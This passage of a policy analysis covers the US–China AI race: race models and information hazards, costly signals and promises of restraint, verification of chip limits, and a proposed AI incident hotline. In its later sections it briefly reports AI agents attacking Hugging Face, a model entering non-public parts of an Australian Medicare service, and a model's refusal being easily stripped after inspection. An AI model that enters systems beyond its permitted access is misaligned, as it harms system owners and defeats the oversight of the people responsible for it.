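The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. The teams also have a level of enmity, which is 0 if they don't mind who succeeds and 1 if they think a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

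With two teams and a maximum capability of 2, the model's formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Risk when enmity is 1 | Risk when enmity is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 19% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42% | 23% |

When both sides' capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the enmity is 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70 percent chance of disaster. If the enmity were 0.5, it would choose 0.6, and the chance would fall to 40 percent. Public knowledge is dangerous because the leader can see when its rival is close behind.

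But when enmity is low and skipping precautions brings a large advantage, it can be safer for everyone's capability to be public than for each team to know only its own. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, also note that in the original model, a team that is even slightly ahead is certain to win. When they added luck to the model, they found that public knowledge was often safer than private knowledge, because teams that discover they are far apart compete less. Real AI research involves plenty of luck, so the original warning applies best to a close race that a tiny lead would decide.

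In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the risk comes largely from the long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, when governments are most likely to miscalculate.

Boasts about who is ahead are too unreliable to count as information in either model. Race talk is more likely to matter by increasing enmity. A leader who says that a rival's victory would be a catastrophe is telling people that enmity should be close to 1. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that officials who think this way might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI, much as some people during the Cold War said "better dead than Red".

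### Would there be a race without the word?

Most of the spending on AI would probably continue if politicians stopped talking about a race. OpenAI's founders wanted to build AGI before Google did, and American companies still compete for customers, researchers and investors. Critics of race talk accept much of this. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged that the rhetoric reflected real changes, such as companies competing for a small pool of talent. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) calls for people to stop thinking in terms of a race but says one has long existed in practice. In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke call rivalry between the two countries inevitable for now, although they think the race to AGI is among American companies.

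Denying a real race can be dangerous too. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own programme a few years later. If Beijing seriously tried to build superintelligence, an American government that had dismissed the possibility might not notice in time or might fail to protect its laboratories from spies.

But a government can guard against theft, fund chip factories and watch for a secret project without claiming that the winner will take everything. It could call AI a long competition for customers, as some White House officials have. In that kind of competition, a rival can stay a few months behind and survive, so describing AI this way gives Beijing less reason to think that slowing down would be fatal.

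## What could make an assurance about AI believable?

Calling AI a long competition might frighten a rival less, but a government that secretly expected a decisive race could say the same thing. To convince its rival, a peaceful government has to do something that would require a hostile one to sacrifice too much, or accept limits that would still hold if it later turned hostile.

### Signals that governments and companies can send

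In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), CSET researchers Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner apply the four kinds of costly signal to AI. A government can tie its hands by publishing a policy on military AI or voting for a UN resolution. It can sink costs by building facilities to test models, or take on instalment costs by accepting ongoing checks on the chips in its data centres. It can also take on reducible costs by funding research into models that people can interpret.

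The researchers examined military AI, the US government's promotion of "democratic AI", and companies' releases of language models. In the second case, Washington signals that it cares about human rights by linking AI to them, but this can also alienate partners who don't and expose it to charges of hypocrisy. In the third case, the researchers praised Anthropic for holding back its model Claude until another company had released a similar product. Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time, and Altman objected to how the study compared OpenAI with Anthropic.

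CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* advises governments to consider whether to reveal an AI capability, how, and through which channel. It also recommends that they rehearse crises with rivals as well as allies, so that each side learns how the other interprets its signals.

The researchers warned that companies lead much of AI development and may want different things from their own governments. Their positions diverged in autumn 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic proposed limits on AI while Trump told the United Nations that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control it. Officials in Beijing could reasonably have doubted that either message represented American plans, though they may not distinguish between American companies and the government. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research showing that Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo,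 Google's Go-playing program, as an extension of American state power.

### Why a large AI lead makes promises harder to believe

Patell and Guest address the fear that one country's AI will become powerful enough to threaten the survival of any other country. They call this use of AI "trampling". Nobody knows whether such an advantage is possible, but a government that expected to be trampled might attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could show that it would not trample its rivals even if it could.

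The United States could race to build superintelligence and still promise not to use it to threaten other countries' survival, so a believable promise of this kind of restraint would not rule out that it was racing.

Paying a large sum in advance would not make the promise believable. In a hypothetical case, a war would cost a government 5 units, and dominating the world would be worth 10 to an aggressive government but nothing to a restrained one. The restrained government would pay up to 5 to persuade its rival not to attack. The aggressive one would pay up to:

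5 (the war it avoids) + 10 (the domination it gains later) = 15

Sunk and instalment costs do not make an assurance believable, because a government bears them whatever it does later. An aggressive government would therefore accept any such cost that a restrained one would.

Tying hands, by contrast, could make even an aggressive government keep its promise, if the penalty for breaking it were more than 10. The rival would then be safe without knowing which kind of government it faced. But audience costs seem to be weakest for promises of restraint, and other countries might no longer be strong enough to punish the United States.

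Patell and Guest also describe "foreclosure guarantees", which would make trampling impossible or extremely difficult, not just expensive. Their main proposals use a mix of mechanisms.

| Proposal | What makes it credible | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks about how the US would use advanced AI | Little on their own, but they can prepare the way for costlier steps | Officials can speak only for the present |
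| Write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that AI models follow | Tied hands, or a foreclosure guarantee if no one could make the models break the rules | Developers can't yet make models obey reliably |
| Build limits on dangerous abilities into AI chips | A foreclosure guarantee | The technology may take years, and ordinary research can also lead to weapons |
| Appoint officials with a record of restraint | Reputation | Foreigners may not know the record, and power can change people |
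| Publish strict rules for the government's own use of AI, and pay for research to make models follow them | Tied hands, plus some sunk and instalment costs | The government would want obedient models anyway |
| Give Congress more control over secret weapons and first strikes | Tied hands | It could suggest that new AI weapons are close |
| Keep valuable AI chips in another country, which could seize them after an American attack | Reducible costs | The US might take them back by force |

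The details of such laws would matter. A 2014 bill on war powers defined a significant armed conflict as combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An AI-run attack could involve no soldiers and end in an afternoon, in which case Congress would have no say under that definition.

Storing chips abroad is one of the more promising ideas because the United States could still use them remotely. But it would have to store enough of them that losing them would outweigh what it expected to gain by attacking, and the loss might matter little to a country that dominated the world.

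Patell and Guest also consider weapons that could fire only after an enemy attack, and systems that would shut down American data centres if the United States struck first. Both would need a way to recognise an attack that neither country could fool. Patell and Guest call these ideas speculative and say the United States is very unlikely to accept such limits today.

Restraint looks more practical if the rival is unsure what will happen. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI could give one country this much power, a 40 percent chance that the United States would get it first, and a 50 percent chance that it would then trample China:

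0.50 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.10

If modest measures reduced the last figure to 30 percent, the total risk would fall from 10 percent to 6 percent. That might be enough to prevent an attack if Beijing would go to war only over a risk above, say, 8 percent. These numbers are illustrative, and a theoretical paper can't show which measures Chinese officials would find reassuring.

### Can a government bind the one that follows it?

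Even a completely sincere president can't promise how the next one will behave. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. If Beijing were 90 percent sure that the current president would keep a promise, and thought each successor had a 75 percent chance of doing the same, its confidence after two more presidents would be:

0.90 × 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.51

The same leader can also change, particularly after gaining a power that nobody has had before.

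American AI diplomacy has changed with the presidency. As of April 2025, the Trump administration had not said whether it would continue the AI talks with China begun in Geneva, according to *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). The talks had still not resumed shortly before the May 2026 summit, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*. The Biden administration had also persuaded more than 50 countries to join a declaration on military AI, but Trump's AI Action Plan largely sidestepped the subject, according to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank.

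A treaty is harder to abandon than a speech, but a government can still withdraw from one. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting their missile defences, and George W. Bush withdrew from it in 2002 after giving six months' notice.

Xi may stay in office longer than any American president, which could make his promises more durable. But China has no independent court or opposition to hold him to them. In 2015 he said at the White House that China did not intend to militarise the disputed Spratly Islands, but China later put missiles there.

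A government can still make it hard for a successor to break a promise quickly. If it moved a large share of its chips abroad, a hostile successor would need months or years to replace them, and the rival might notice the replacement under way. The rival would then depend less on the successor's character than on its own ability to notice a change in time.

### How could a rival check limits on AI?

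According to Patell and Guest, a rival would need to check that the AI systems it knows about are within the agreed limits and that there are no others. Satellite images can't settle either point, and the main proposals for doing so each require a country to reveal something it would prefer to hide.

| Method | What it could show | How ready it is in late 2026 | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
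| Chip registry | Who owns each advanced chip and where it should be | Makers have serial numbers and sales records, but the US and China share no register | How much computing power a country has, including its armed forces |
| Data centre inspection | Whether the declared chips are there, and any undeclared ones with them | Inspectors could count chips now, but checking their use is harder | Customers, layout and weak points that a saboteur could exploit |
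| Records of training runs | Whether a developer used more computing than an agreement allows | Researchers have designed methods, but rival governments don't use them | Training methods and data |
| On-chip mechanisms | Where a chip is, or whether it is doing banned work | Basic location checks exist, while chips that enforce complex limits may take years | The chip's location and use, and possibly a way in for spies |

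Inspectors wouldn't need to examine every chip. If a country had registered a million chips and secretly moved 10,000 of them, a random check of 300 would find at least one missing with a probability of:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

But the check would miss chips that were never on the register. Smugglers may have brought about a million restricted Nvidia chips into China, and Washington would have to trust Beijing's count of the chips Huawei makes.

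Training records could show how a developer had used its chips. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally save a copy of the model they were training. The developer would also record its data and settings, and an inspector could repeat a short part of the training to see whether it led from one saved copy to the next. Small differences in how chips calculate make this check harder, and both sides would need to trust the computers running it.

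Location checks are more advanced. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that could estimate a chip's location, partly by timing its messages to the company's servers. Beijing was suspicious of the H20, so it would probably object to an American company running such a system.

Checking what a finished model can do may be harder still, because a government could show inspectors a model that refused to help with an attack, then easily remove the refusal. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* calls for faster work on verification so countries that distrust each other can make agreements. In late 2026, inspectors could probably check a limit on the number of chips at declared sites, but nobody could reliably verify a promise that no secret superintelligence project existed.

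### What would an AI incident channel need?

The channel for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing announced in September is much less ambitious, because it requires neither side to accept limits. Even so, public statements left out what counts as an incident, who would staff the channel, and what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

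On 24 September a reporter asked China's foreign ministry to confirm that it had agreed to a hotline. Its spokesman suggested asking "the competent department" but didn't name it, Yicai reported. Responsibility is unclear in Washington too. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American bodies or groups of agencies with something to contribute on advanced AI, none of them clearly in charge.

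After the May summit, Elmgren and Koh, researchers at a think tank called the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, published a more detailed design in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. They suggest that each country pair its diplomats with technical experts: the State Department with CAISI, which tests American models, and China's foreign ministry with its internet regulator. They prefer civilian agencies because political disputes often interrupt military contacts.

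They define an incident as an event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. They would exclude deliberate attacks by either government, because otherwise each alert would become an accusation.

A near miss from spring 2026 shows how hard it would be to set the threshold. During the conflict with Iran, an American military analyst used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship, and the resulting report wrongly said that the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. American forces had begun an operation to board it when a senior analyst noticed the mistake, according to a CNN report that the Chinese commentator Wang Zhiyuan described in September. The Pentagon declined to comment. The error could have caused a military clash, but the operation stopped in time and nobody was hurt, so it might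 not meet Elmgren and Koh's definition.

Beijing would also want a say in the definition. *China, US Launch AI Dialogue* quotes Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, who supports reciprocal reporting of incidents but says China would not accept rules "defined unilaterally by the US". CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University, suggests discussing three kinds of risk: misuse by groups other than governments, malfunctions and wider effects on society. Only the first two seem suitable for an emergency line.

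The governments would also have to decide whether to require replies. Elmgren and Koh want a voluntary channel, which would be easier to set up. But if neither side has to report or reply, silence could mean that there was no incident, that nobody noticed one or that officials chose to hide one. A duty to confirm receipt within an hour would require little from either side and at least make an unanswered alert a clear breach.

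### Would anyone answer?

The United States and China have had a direct line between their leaders since 1998 and another between their defence officials since 2008. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) reviews how China responded in several tense moments to American calls and messages, both on these lines and by other means.

| Year | Event | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | The US accidentally bombed China's embassy in Belgrade | China's president refused Bill Clinton's call for several days |
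| 2001 | A US spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided | China's foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the American ambassador |
| 2016 | A Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone | The ship acknowledged radio messages, then ignored them |
| 2020 | China feared that Trump would start a crisis before the election | General Mark Milley reached his Chinese counterpart and reassured him |
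| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan | The US defence secretary and Milley couldn't reach their counterparts |
| 2023 | The US shot down a Chinese balloon | China refused the defence secretary's call |

Freeman and McFarland say that many Chinese officials see hotlines as seat belts for speeders, because they believe hotlines make the United States more willing to take risks near China. Chinese officials also rarely want to speak to Americans until their leaders have agreed on a response, which may take days. Beijing is much more willing to negotiate new hotlines than to use them, especially when it wants to repair relations after a crisis. Its agreement to an AI channel is therefore better evidence that it wanted calmer relations in September than that it would answer an alert sent through the channel.

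The evidence on hotlines is mixed. Crisis Group, which studies how to prevent wars, says the existing US–China mechanisms have contributed to stability and notes that there has been no major incident since 2001. *Call Me Maybe* finds little empirical evidence about how well hotlines work in general. A peaceful period doesn't show that hotlines worked, because both governments had other reasons to avoid a war.

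An AI channel could avoid some of these problems. Freeman and McFarland describe a proposal for a text-only line that would let a junior official confirm receipt without commenting. Speed would matter more than it did for earlier hotlines, since an AI cyberattack could spread in minutes. Calls on the existing defence line require 48 hours' notice, according to Elmgren and Koh.

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren also propose regular meetings, modelled on a 1998 agreement about military encounters at sea. Officials would agree on definitions, exchange routine information and review past incidents. They would then already know whom to contact in an emergency.

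### When would an alert reveal something about intentions?

A warning about a shared danger, such as criminals stealing a powerful model, would be useful and fairly believable, but it would reveal little about the sender's own plans. Kyle Chan suggested starting by sharing limited information about incidents, including what was already public, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). That would be good practice for both sides, but they would give up almost nothing by doing it.

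A government would risk more by reporting its own failure. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposed that American officials begin the September talks by explaining how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and then take questions. The incident was already public, so most of the risk would have come from the questions, since honest answers might reveal what the agents could do and which safeguards had failed.

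A report of a failure that nobody else knew about would be stronger evidence. Whoever reported it would risk embarrassment, lawsuits and attacks exploiting the weakness. A government hiding a superintelligence project would risk even more by reporting an accident there, because the report could expose the project. Still, it could report minor failures elsewhere to look honest, so the other government would need to check the reports against its own intelligence.

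Governments can't report failures that companies keep from them. Information Age reported that an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service in June 2026, and that the Australian government didn't hear about it until September. China has little reason to expect a warning within hours if an American ally waited three months.

Reassuring a rival can also be politically risky at home. When Milley's contacts with his Chinese counterpart became public in 2021, Trump said they would amount to treason if the reports were true. An official who expects that reaction may hesitate to call, but a call made despite the risk is more credible.

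### Could the channel make things worse?

Sceptics worry that either government could exploit the channel by sending a false alarm to make the other halt its work, or by asking for technical details and using them to plan an attack. Beijing might also demand concessions in return for taking part, as it has with earlier mechanisms. Elmgren and Koh think this is less likely if both governments believe they need the channel. They propose limiting messages to technical facts about the incident, which would reduce the risk of misuse but make it harder for the receiver to judge whether an alert was genuine.

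The objection that a channel can take the place of limits is harder to answer. Trump agreed to the alert system in September while saying he was reluctant to add new guardrails, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Wang made a similar point in China, writing that the hotline deals with crashes but not with the race. A government could point to the channel as proof that it took the dangers seriously and then change nothing about how its companies build AI.

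But that would be a reason to add limits rather than give up the channel, which might still stop one country from mistaking the other's malfunction for an attack. In October Senator Maria Cantwell proposed a hotline to Beijing, along with mandatory safety standards and independent audits for advanced American models, according to Prokerala's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* (2026). Congress could adopt the standards and audits without waiting for China to agree to the hotline.
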